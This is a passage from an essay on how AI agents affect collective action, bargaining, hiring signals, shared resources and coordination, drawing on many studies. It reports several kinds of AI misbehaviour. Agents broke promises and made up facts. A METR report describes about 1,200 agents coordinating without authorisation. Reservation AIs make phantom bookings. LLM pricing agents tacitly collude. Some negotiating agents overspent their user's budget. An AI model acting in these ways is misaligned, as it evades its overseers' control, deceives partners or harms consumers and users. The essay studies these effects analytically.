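Better bargaining can even discourage people from joining. Wakayama and Yamato compared efficient agreements with a cruder system in which each participant decides how much to give. In their example with two people, each joins about 95% of the time under the efficient agreement and 90% under the cruder system. As the group grows, participation falls under both, and eventually fewer people join the efficient agreement than the cruder system. Members of the efficient agreement provide more of the public good, so staying out and enjoying what they provide becomes more attractive. When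 the group is large enough and people value the good highly enough, the cruder system can leave everyone better off.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports an experiment in which people played Dixit and Olson's game. The groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than the theory predicts, particularly when they were larger. Talking beforehand did little to help people coordinate. They may have done better than predicted because of motives such as fairness, which a representative that looks after only its user's money would lack. If so, people who delegate the decision to such representatives could do worse than people who make it themselves.

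### Two parties and more than two

*Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen, 2016) models contract negotiations in which people either must take part or may stay away. With two parties, every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency requirement is efficient, whether or not they can stay away. With more than two parties who may stay away, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations. Public goods are the main example, because some people do better by staying out of the contract and benefiting from what the others agree to do.

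An experiment with AI agents shows that contracts can work well between two parties. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models cross a board of coloured squares, paying for each square with a chip of the same colour. On many boards, at least one player lacked the chips it needed. In one version of the game, players could promise to cover each other's later moves and then break the promise. The researchers let players negotiate contracts before the first move, and software or a judge model enforced them. Under one kind of contract, a player immediately scored zero if it couldn't deliver a chip it had promised. The agents could cooperate more with contracts they negotiated themselves than with ordinary trading.

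This supports part of Krier's argument, since AI agents can write terms that make a promise credible. Wyse and colleagues note that without such terms, there may be little reason to trust a promise from an agent that people can start and shut down at will. But each game had only two players, both copies of the same model, so no third player could benefit from a contract without signing it. The experiment therefore tests whether contracts help agents trust each other, but does not test free riding.

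*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) similarly concludes that even if negotiation were free, companies would still replace too many workers with AI, because the obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs. In its model, each company's automation harms other companies through the product market, so they would all gain from an agreement to automate less. A company can't fix this by bargaining with its own workers, because the harm falls on other companies. Even if the companies agree with one another to automate less, each still does better by automating more while the rest hold back.

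### When only you know your price

Now suppose the residents have the right to clean air, so the factory needs everyone's consent. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions like this one. Everyone affected must agree, only they know what a yes is worth to them, and one person's value reveals nothing about another's. Under very mild conditions, the chance that the group reaches an efficient agreement tends to zero as the group grows.

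A small case shows why size matters. Suppose the pollution does either $20 or $100 of harm to each resident, with equal chances, and the factory gains $80 per resident. If there are two residents, the factory gains $160, so the project is worthwhile unless both suffer $100 of harm. The following rule works:

- A resident who reports $20 of harm gets $60.
- A resident who reports $100 gets $100, provided that the other reported $20.
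- If both report $100, the factory drops the project.

A resident who suffers $20 of harm comes out $40 ahead if she tells the truth. If she claims $100, she comes out $80 ahead half the time and gains nothing the other half, which also averages $40. A resident who suffers $100 of harm would lose money by reporting $20. The factory never pays more than the $160 it gains.

With 10,000 residents, the factory gains $800,000 and the total harm will be close to $600,000, so the project should go ahead. But a resident who suffers $20 of harm can now claim $100 at almost no risk, because one report among 10,000 hardly ever decides whether the project goes ahead. To get her to report truthfully, the factory has to pay her nearly as much as it pays someone who suffers $100. Paying every resident on these terms takes about $1 million, which is more than the factory gains. Going ahead only some of the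 time doesn't help, because it reduces the factory's gains and the necessary payments in the same proportion.

The failure comes mostly from the residents' incentive to exaggerate, which would remain even if an AI system could collect all 10,000 reports in a second. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that a yes would be efficient, and knows that the others know it, yet the chance of a yes tends to zero.

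Krier's bargaining club removes some of the temptation to exaggerate, because most members can't raise the common price by overstating their harm. But if every member has to agree, the price must be high enough for those who suffer $100 of harm. All 10,000 members would then get $100 each, which the factory couldn't afford even if nobody lied. If the club could accept $70 a head on everyone's behalf, the factory would pay $700,000 and go ahead, but the residents who suffer $100 would each be $30 worse off and would not have agreed. Krier's fee on high claims would discourage exaggeration, but it would also fall on people who really suffer a lot, and they could not be allowed to refuse it.

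The same problem seems to occur in real negotiations. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) cites research on American oil fields, where owners broadly agreed that it was efficient to run each field as a single unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully run that way. Case studies of other property reforms also suggest that agreement takes longer when there are more parties and more uncertainty about what each stands to gain or lose. These cases can't separate the effect of private information from that of every other obstacle, but the oil field owners had great difficulty agreeing even though they were commercial owners with a lot of money at stake.

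### Changing the assumptions

Both results depend on assumptions that people can sometimes change. Dixit and Olson assume that outsiders benefit from whatever the participants buy. If a group can exclude people who don't pay, as a private gym does, those people have a reason to join. AI could make exclusion cheaper by metering who uses what and charging them automatically. But it can't exclude one resident from clean air, and excluding people from a good that costs nothing extra to share is wasteful.

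Exclusion can also fail when the group is willing to sell access later. Ellingsen and Paltseva describe two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. They would gain most by splitting the cost of the good cable, which would leave each 8 better off. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other does best by buying the cheap cable and selling access to it for 10. The buyer then ends up 5 better off and the family that refused 10 better off. If the buyer could commit never to sell access, refusing would leave a family worse off than contributing. Ellingsen and Paltseva adopt Dixit and Olson's assumption that a family that refuses to take part can't make an offer of its own before the purchase. This assumption, which they admit is debatable, helps explain why a deal between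 only two parties can fail here.

Compulsory participation drops the assumption that people may stay away from the bargaining. If all three neighbours must bargain together and already know what the lamp is worth to each of them, they can split the cost and gain $5 each. Dixit and Olson also outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found laboratory support for this in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. Few players voluntarily joined a coalition whose rules required members to take full account of one another's benefits. When everyone had to take part in negotiating a minimum contribution, groups often came close to the best possible outcome.

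In the factory case, requiring all 10,000 residents to negotiate doesn't reduce their reason to exaggerate if they can still veto the deal. They would need a rule that lets a majority or a court overrule the rest, so the deal would no longer require everyone's agreement. Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest a related change, in which people no longer own all their actions individually. For instance, if the residents own an asset collectively, they can decide together how to use it, and no single owner can free ride on the others' agreement.

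Another possibility is to relax the rule that the parties must finance the deal themselves. The factory needs about $1 million to win everyone's consent but gains only $800,000. If a government added the missing $200,000, the residents and the factory would all agree, and the project's benefits would still exceed its harm by $200,000. But if the money came from taxes, it would come from people who never agreed to the deal.

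Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, loosens the budget differently, requiring it to balance only on average, and drops the assumption that residents' values are unrelated. If scientists find that a pollutant is dangerous, for example, many people will raise their estimates of the harm at once, so other people's reports help a mediator judge whether a particular claim is plausible. Pesendorfer shows that large groups can then decide efficiently. In the simplest version of his scheme, however, people who report high harm receive compensation only if everyone reports high harm. They would have a tiny chance of an enormous payment but would nearly always get nothing, and few real residents would accept that. Lehrer and Neeman show that if people know a lot about their neighbours but little about distant members of the group, voluntary bargaining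 that treats everyone alike still fails as the group grows.

AI might address the problem of private values more directly, by revealing or verifying what people want. In the factory case, residents who suffer $100 of harm might only need to prove it, say with medical records. The factory could then assume that anyone without proof suffers only $20. It would pay about $600,000 in total, and everyone could agree. This is an advantage over human negotiators, who can't easily check 10,000 claims without exposing private information. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that would let agents share what is necessary while keeping the underlying data hidden.

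Such methods could prove that a claim matches a medical record, but it is harder to prove how much someone values a view or a quiet Sunday. Krier also wants users to be able to customise their agents very freely and to have complete control over the profiles the agents build of them. A user with that much control could teach her agent to overstate her preferences, and a cryptographic proof would then show only that her claim matches a dishonest profile. A loyal agent might well suggest this to her, since it would bring her more money.

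Even perfect verification would not affect the participation problem. The three neighbours already know the lamp is worth $10 to each of them, and each still gains most if the other two buy it.

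## When AI helps each person and leaves the group worse off

The tenants' legal fund had a collective action problem before anyone had AI, but AI can also create new ones. If a tool helps its user partly by making others worse off, everyone has a reason to use it, and everyone may be worse off when they all do. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make many markets more efficient, but they acknowledge that this could happen. It can arise when people compete for a fixed prize, crowd a channel with limited capacity, or deplete a shared resource.

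### Competing for a fixed prize

Ten equally good applicants want a job worth $1,000 to whoever gets it. The employer can't tell them apart, so each has a 10% chance. A $20 AI tool doubles its user's weight in the draw, like a second raffle ticket. If *k* of the other nine use the tool, an applicant's chance is 2/(11 + *k*) with it and 1/(10 + *k*) without it.

| Other applicants who use the tool | Her chance without it | Her chance with it | Her gain from buying it, after the $20 |
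|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18.2% | $62 |
| 4 | 7.1% | 13.3% | $42 |
| 9 | 5.3% | 10% | $27 |

Each applicant is better off buying the tool whatever the others do, and a loyal AI representative would say so. But when all ten buy it, each still has a 10% chance and is $20 poorer. If the seller then offers an upgrade that doubles an applicant's weight again for another $20, the same calculation applies. After five rounds, each applicant has spent $100, the full value of a 10% chance of the job.

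The applicants would all gain from an agreement not to buy the tool, and if AI makes bargaining nearly effortless, they could draft one in seconds. But an applicant who stays out and buys the tool has an 18.2% chance, while the others have about 9% each. This is the participation problem that Dixit and Olson described, except that here staying out harms the people who joined.

The loss also depends on the prize being fixed. If the tool taught applicants to do the job better, the employer would get more for the money, and some of the $200 would be well spent.

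### What a cover letter used to tell employers

Real writing tools cost far less than $20 per application and save time, but applicants can still lose if the tools make letters less useful to employers. A letter can be useful because it takes effort. If a programmer who understands a job can write a convincing letter about it in two minutes, while one who doesn't would need much longer, a convincing letter is some evidence that the writer understands the job, which economists call a signal. When AI can write an equally convincing letter for anyone, the employer learns much less from it.

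Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each engaged with the particular job.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher helped an applicant about as much as cutting her bid by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. By the spring of 2024, it helped only as much as a $15 cut. Applications from the website's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT. Higher scores also stopped predicting that the freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating.

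To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle when applicants can compete only on price. Average wages fall by 5%. Workers' total surplus, meaning what they gain from the market after their costs, falls by 4%, even though they no longer spend time writing applications. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, and end up very slightly better off.

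In the simulation, the average worker loses, but the weakest workers get more jobs. Many less able freelancers would therefore vote against a ban on the tool, unlike the ten equal applicants in the other example, who would all have welcomed one. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave some weight to a well-tailored application.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website in the months after it introduced its writing tool in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without it. Access appears to have raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, from 7.4% to 7.8%. This estimate is fragile, and it could disappear if the two groups' chances were already changing at slightly different rates before the tool was introduced.

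The effect on everyone else is clearer. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% overall. It weakened by 36% even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it and trusted all letters less. A worker who still spent time on her own letter therefore gained less from it. The tool's users caused that loss, and none of them had a reason to take it into account.

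But Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, in the share of jobs that employers filled, or in the share that freelancers completed. Employers seem to have relied more on other information, such as workers' reputation scores, whose link to the chance of a reply grew by 22%. This is good evidence that a market can adapt to the loss of one signal, at least for a few months and where employers can see past reviews. The finding is less reassuring for newcomers, who have no reviews yet.

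Qian and Yu (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, an employer can see applicants' qualifications and work history but must rely on applicants' own reports for everything else. Applicants differ in how easily they can manipulate those reports. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule gets closer to ignoring the reports and choosing on the record alone. Qian and Yu propose that the employer accept people with strong records directly and let some of the others compete through their reports.

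### When the tool doesn't help its user

All of this is a collective action problem only if using AI benefits the individual, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but the applicants got no more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

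University applicants may even harm themselves by using AI. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), 56% of applicants in the latest admissions round sent at least one essay that detection software flagged as mainly AI-written. The AI-written essays were better, but the applicants who sent them were admitted less often than similar applicants who wrote their own. Admissions officers could often spot AI-written essays, and they marked down those they suspected. Applicants who know this have a selfish reason to stop, so good advice would be enough in this case. But the penalty will last only as long as readers can spot the essays. If better AI makes them harder to detect, using it could again give applicants an advantage over each other.

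AI might also make signals more informative. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI makes applicants look more alike under some conditions and reveals differences in skill more clearly under others. Much depends on whether more able people also benefit more from the tool. The evidence from Freelancer.com is mixed. The tool helped workers whose letters had been generic the most, which narrowed the gap. But better writers spent longer editing its drafts, and the same worker was more likely to win a job when she edited for longer. Cui and colleagues warn that the editing may not be the cause, since workers probably put more effort into applications for jobs that suit them.

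### Crowding a shared channel

Suppose 100 workers are looking for jobs with ten employers, and each employer has time to read 20 applications. If every worker applies for the two jobs that suit her best, and the applications are evenly spread, employers read all of them.

Now AI makes applying effortless. A worker who applies for all ten jobs while the others still apply for two will have nearly all ten applications read. If everybody does this, each employer receives 100 applications and reads 20 at random. Each worker again has two applications read on average, but for jobs determined by chance instead of the two that suit her best. A worker who goes back to sending only two does even worse, because employers will read an average of 0.4 of them.

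Shahidi and colleagues give job applications as an example of this kind of congestion. When AI makes tailored letters easy to write, employers receive many more of them, so screening takes more work and it is harder to pick the right person. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 within a few minutes. After ChatGPT, employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, but this was a smaller share of the total, and an application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level.

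AI probably contributed to this increase, but these figures don't show how much. The average number of applications per worker rose fairly modestly, from 10.4 to 12.8. The number of workers who applied grew by 46%, even though the later period was a few months shorter. The additional workers may have applied because AI made applying easier, because it helped them do the coding, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

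Employers can also crowd the job market when AI helps them write posts. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) describes an experiment by the economists Emma Wiles and John Horton in which employers received AI-generated drafts of their job posts. These employers posted more jobs, but the descriptions were less informative, and matching got worse.

One remedy is for employers to use AI as well. If software can read all 100 applications properly, the employer's limit of 20 no longer matters. AI can also interview far more people than a human recruiter can, and an interview may reveal things that a letter doesn't. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which job seekers interviewed by AI did better than those interviewed by people. If this holds up widely, AI could repair much of the damage it does to cover letters.

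AI in hiring could also start a contest between applicants and recruiters. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a cycle in which applicants use AI to get past the filters, and recruiters then feel they need more AI to filter them out. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds a preference that is unrelated to the quality of the candidate. An applicant can therefore gain by finding out which model's writing the employer's software rates highest. Once every applicant has found out, none of them has an advantage, and the employer has learned nothing more about them.

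Another remedy is to limit applications or charge for them. Freelancer.com gives free members six bids a month, while paid plans allow 50, 100 or more. A worker with six bids has to save them for jobs that suit her, so employers can again treat her application as a sign that she fits the job. Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why they saw no large increase in applications after the writing tool arrived. But a limit on each worker doesn't stop more workers from joining, and the increase in workers accounts for much of the growth in Galdin and Silbert's data.

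A fee makes people pay for some of the trouble they cause others. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites might charge for each post, and they point to Cloudflare, a web traffic company that lets website owners charge AI agents for visiting their pages. In the example with ten employers, even a small fee would discourage a worker from applying for the eight jobs that suit her less. But $5 matters more to someone who has been out of work for a year than to someone who already has a job. Setting the same limit for everyone avoids this problem, unless the website sells exemptions, as Freelancer.com in effect does.

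Both remedies also need someone who controls the channel. Freelancer.com can change its limits with a single decision. The workers could get the same result by agreeing to apply only for jobs that suit them, but the later part of the data includes more than 130,000 workers, and each would gain by breaking the agreement.

### Running down what people share

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues give an invented example of a shared resource under strain. Three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their own users a table. The restaurants' AI responds by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system has done what its owner wanted. Trivedi and colleagues argue that more capable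 systems could make such problems worse because they are better at finding opportunities to exploit.

AI can also reduce how much knowledge people share. Programmers used to ask for help on public websites such as Stack Overflow, where anyone could later find the answer, so they added to the common record while solving their own problems. With a chatbot, they can get help without adding to that record. Suppose a programmer and her AI spend half an hour working out how to fix a fault in some new software. Publishing the fix would take her ten minutes and save 100 later programmers five minutes each, more than eight hours in total. But she gets none of that time back, so she leaves the fix in her chat history.

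In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese websites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

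The average quality of posts didn't change noticeably, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, which suggests that the site lost valuable posts as well as easy questions it had already answered. The study doesn't show that programmers are worse off overall, since they save time whenever the chatbot is right. Some of the knowledge also survives because AI companies can learn from their users' conversations, but it then belongs to the company and is no longer a public good.

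Science may face a similar trade-off between what helps a researcher and what helps her field. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

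A plausible reason is that AI works best where data are already plentiful, so it draws researchers towards the same well-studied questions. A scientist who moves to those questions publishes more papers, while the loss of variety is spread over everyone who might have used a discovery made elsewhere. Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't probably overstates how much it helps a career, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt it sooner. It is also hard to say how much harm a narrowing of 4.6% does. If the popular topics are the most promising, concentrating on them could even be sensible.

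### Leaving the checking to others

People who use AI also have to decide how carefully to check its output. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to study the combined effect of these individual decisions. In Hila's account, users who keep finding errors trust the AI less and change how they use it, while those who find the results good enough carry on as before.

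This works reasonably well when the errors affect the person who made the decision, but badly when they affect other people. Suppose ten colleagues each use AI to write one entry in a shared handbook. Checking an entry takes an hour, which the writer values at $50, and spares each of the ten readers, including the writer, an average of $20 in mistakes. As with the legal fund, each writer does better by not checking, although all ten would gain if everyone checked.

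Hila concludes that when people make decisions without consulting each other or having rules to follow, sensible individual choices can create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers the standard of what everyone knows. Hila calls the result "sociotechnical lock-in", an idea that comes partly from the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that an inferior technology can stay dominant because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Once few people check, someone who starts checking again has to do all the extra work and still rely on other people's unchecked work.

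Hila doesn't think this outcome is inevitable or permanent. People who talk to each other can come to expect checking, and a workplace or profession can make it a rule. The handbook's ten authors could agree that no entry goes in until a colleague has read it. Reaching such an agreement is much harder for the millions of strangers who publish on the open web.

Hila's argument is theoretical, and the problem's severity depends on what checking costs. If AI could check an entry reliably for $5, each writer would pay for it to get her own $20 benefit, and the dilemma would disappear. But if the checking software makes the same mistakes as the software that wrote the entry, the $5 check would catch few errors.

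### When other people gain as well

AI that helps one person can also help the people she deals with. Cui and colleagues mention research in which job seekers had better employment outcomes when software corrected their writing without generating text for them, and employers were just as satisfied. If correcting a good electrician's spelling keeps an employer from passing her over, both gain. The applicant who would otherwise have been hired may lose, but the employer has hired the better person.

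*Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people in a negotiation experiment benefited when others had an AI negotiate for them. Participants could use AI as an adviser, as a coach, or as a delegate that negotiated on their behalf. In games with the delegate, people who didn't use it gained an average of 0.218, while those who did gained 0.201. Users seem to have benefited too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Non-users apparently benefited because the delegate found deals that were better for everyone.

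This is the opposite of the problem with the ten job applicants, because too few people used the AI delegate. People in the experiment were reluctant to give up control of their own negotiations, and those who kept control missed out on better deals, as did their counterparts. A fee on AI use might help an employer with 100 applications for one job, but here it would have made matters worse by discouraging people from using the delegate.

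## Do organisations coordinate better than individuals when both have AI?

People who let an AI negotiate for them will often face a company or government agency that has done the same. Kulveit expects institutions to gain more from AI than individuals do. An institution has three possible advantages over a group of people with AI representatives, though each can fail: its AIs can share one objective and one memory, it can pay for more computing power, and it already has the authority to settle disputes among its members.

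### One objective and one memory

Suppose a property company uses ten AI agents to manage a building with 100 tenants. When a tenant tells the repairs agent that she has had a pay rise, the agent that sets rents can learn of it immediately. The tenants' 100 representatives start with separate memories, and each has to decide what to tell the others. A tenant who wants to stay on good terms with the landlord may not want her neighbours to know that she would never join a rent strike. The company's agents don't need to persuade each other to resist the strike, because they all work for the landlord.

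How much this helps depends on how well AI agents work together, and many have done so badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. The two agents had to add different features to the same software, each in its own workspace, and could message each other at any time. The features were compatible, so the agents had no conflict of interest. Yet pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both.

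Messages made the agents' code clash less often but didn't make the pairs more successful. Agents ignored direct questions or sent information too late for their partner to use. They also broke explicit promises and misjudged what their partner was doing. Among people, a broken promise often points to a conflict of interest, but these agents had the same goal.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) likewise found that two agents with different information did worse together than one agent alone. Some agents made up facts, while others failed to ask their partner for facts they lacked.

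A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, but agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, and some of it gets lost. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using the same tools and the same amount of computation. The teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that could be divided into parts, to 70% worse, on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time.

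The company therefore gains little from having many agents when one could do the job. A tenant's representative also has one memory and one objective, so the tenant is at no disadvantage on a job of that size. The company's advantage should be greatest on large jobs that divide easily, such as checking 1,000 leases for the same mistake.

Adding more agents may not help much either. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), teams of seven agents didn't fail significantly less often than teams of three. Teams of similar agents had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but they had more trouble recovering from mistakes. If a company runs ten copies of one model, they may therefore communicate well but persist in the same mistake. Tenants who use different models might catch more of each other's errors.

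CooperBench tested models from 2025, and newer ones may work together better. These studies also compare teams with single agents, or one kind of team with another, whereas Kulveit's premise is about whether agents with the same owner coordinate better than agents with different owners. They probably do, because the tenants' representatives can misunderstand each other in all the same ways and also have things to hide. But these experiments don't measure how large that advantage is.

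### Authority to settle disputes

If the 100 tenants were 100 departments of one company, the legal fund would be easy to fill. The chief executive could take $100 from each department's budget, and no department could free ride or hold out for better terms. Organisations had this advantage long before AI, and they keep it even when AI makes bargaining easier.

Authority can also make AI agents work together better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven systems for running teams of agents. The teams often did little better than a single agent. In one breakdown, about 42% of the failures came from poor design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, and another 37% came from agents failing to pass on information or making conflicting assumptions. Someone with the power to assign roles and declare a job finished can prevent some of these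 failures, but the tenants would first have to agree on who that should be.

Central checking helps too. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members worked separately multiplied errors about 17 times, while a central coordinator that checked the work limited this to about four times. Tenants could appoint such a coordinator for their own AIs, but it could make a reluctant tenant do her part only if they had all given it that power. They would then have created an institution, as workers do when they form a union.

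Authority works less well when managers and owners want different things. If a manager's bonus depends on this year's profit, he may tell the company's AI to put off repairs that will cost the owners three times as much later. The AI then settles every dispute between departments in his favour, and the company becomes better coordinated in pursuing a goal its owners would not choose. If the owners are thousands of small shareholders, they face a collective action problem in trying to stop him.

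The agents may also ignore the institution's authority altogether. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation. This shows that AI agents can work together in large numbers, and that the institution running them may not control how they do so.

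### Paying for better AI

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides unequal access to AI agents into three parts: whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one strong agent, particularly if they differ from each other. A company can afford more agents, and better ones, than an individual can.

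In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then haggled without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people. Employees carried out the deals from only one version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time.

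People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, at an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so people with the weaker model could not make up for their disadvantage with tougher instructions.

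The people who lost out hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues in a friendly market, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But if people elsewhere also fail to notice such losses, they will have no reason to organise against them.

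*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated negotiations over electronic goods, vehicles and homes. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, weaker models paid up to about 2% more when they replaced the buyer. When they replaced the seller, they received 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case. Weaker models also made more blunders. One small model went over its user's budget about 12% of the time, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents paid more than the list price after telling the seller how much they could spend.

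These models are old by now, but even a gap of 2% can matter a lot to a large organisation. Suppose a company lets 1,000 flats at $1,500 a month, and better AI raises each rent by 2%. The company gains $30,000 a month, while each tenant loses $30. If the better system costs $5,000 a month to develop and maintain, the company will buy it, but no tenant will spend that much to save $30.

A software vendor could help the tenants by selling them an equally good system for $10 a month each. It would earn $10,000 a month from 1,000 tenants, and each tenant would be $20 better off. Unlike with the legal fund, nobody could free ride, because the vendor can refuse to serve people who don't pay. The two sides would still be spending money to cancel out each other's efforts, like the job applicants who all bought the same tool, but the tenants would no longer be losing to the company.

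A lawsuit is harder for individuals because an organisation can justify spending more on computation. Suppose a company puts a clause in all 1,000 of its leases that costs each tenant $500 a year, and one tenant asks a court to strike it down. Losing would cost the company $500,000 a year, so it can sensibly spend $100,000 on computation to win. The tenant can't sensibly spend more than the clause costs her. The tenants together have as much at stake as the company, but if the ruling covers everyone, each has a reason to let somebody else pay for the case. The company then has more computing power partly because the tenants face a collective action problem.

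More computation also brings smaller and smaller gains on many tasks, so Sharp and colleagues suggest that a cheap, "good-enough" service could handle most everyday needs even if the best systems kept an advantage. They say falling prices and easier interfaces could narrow the gap, while expensive premium services and companies' private data could widen it. On the whole, they expect most people to have basic agents but inequality to persist in the most valuable uses.

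*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a proposal to give agents credentials, so that people could make sure their agents dealt only with others of similar ability. This might work in a market with many sellers, but it would do little for a tenant who has to deal with her landlord, whatever AI he uses. However, the paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce one existing inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users.

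### How rival companies' AIs keep prices high

Competing companies have no common owner, memory or manager. They would still all gain from higher prices, which AI can help them reach without any agreement.

Take two property companies that each earn $10,000 a month from a street when rents are low and $15,000 when both charge high rents. If one cuts its rents while the other doesn't, it earns $20,000 that month, but from then on both charge low rents. Cutting therefore gains it $5,000 once and loses it $5,000 in every later month. If *d* is what a dollar next month is worth to the company today, high rents last as long as

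5,000*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5,000, so *d* ≥ 1/2.

Most companies are far more patient than that. Economists call it tacit collusion when companies keep prices high in this way without talking to each other.

If five companies share the same street, each earns $6,000 a month at high rents and $4,000 at low ones. A company that cuts its rents earns $20,000 for one month, a gain of $14,000, but then loses $2,000 every month afterwards, so high rents last only if *d* is at least 7/8. It takes seven months of low rents to cancel the gain, compared with one month when there were only two companies. It also becomes harder to tell who cut first. Tacit collusion is possible, unlike the legal fund, because each company can see what the others charge and respond the next month.

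*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would do this by themselves. Two agents set prices for competing companies over 300 rounds. Each could see both prices and its own sales and profit, and kept notes for later rounds. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions didn't suggest colluding or punishing price cuts. They could communicate only through their prices.

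The agents soon charged more than competing sellers would. The original experiments used GPT-4. Fish and colleagues repeated one of them in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2. Each item cost 1 to supply. In the standard model of competition the price would be 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both companies would charge 1.92. The GPT-5.2 agents charged 1.79 on average.

The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it set slightly higher prices. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them. Agents whose instructions reminded them of long-run profit earned close to a monopolist's profits, while agents whose instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more charged less, though still more than competitive prices. A shopkeeper could therefore contribute to collusion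 without meaning to, and asking the AI wouldn't necessarily reveal it. When asked, GPT-4 said it would not help anyone collude.

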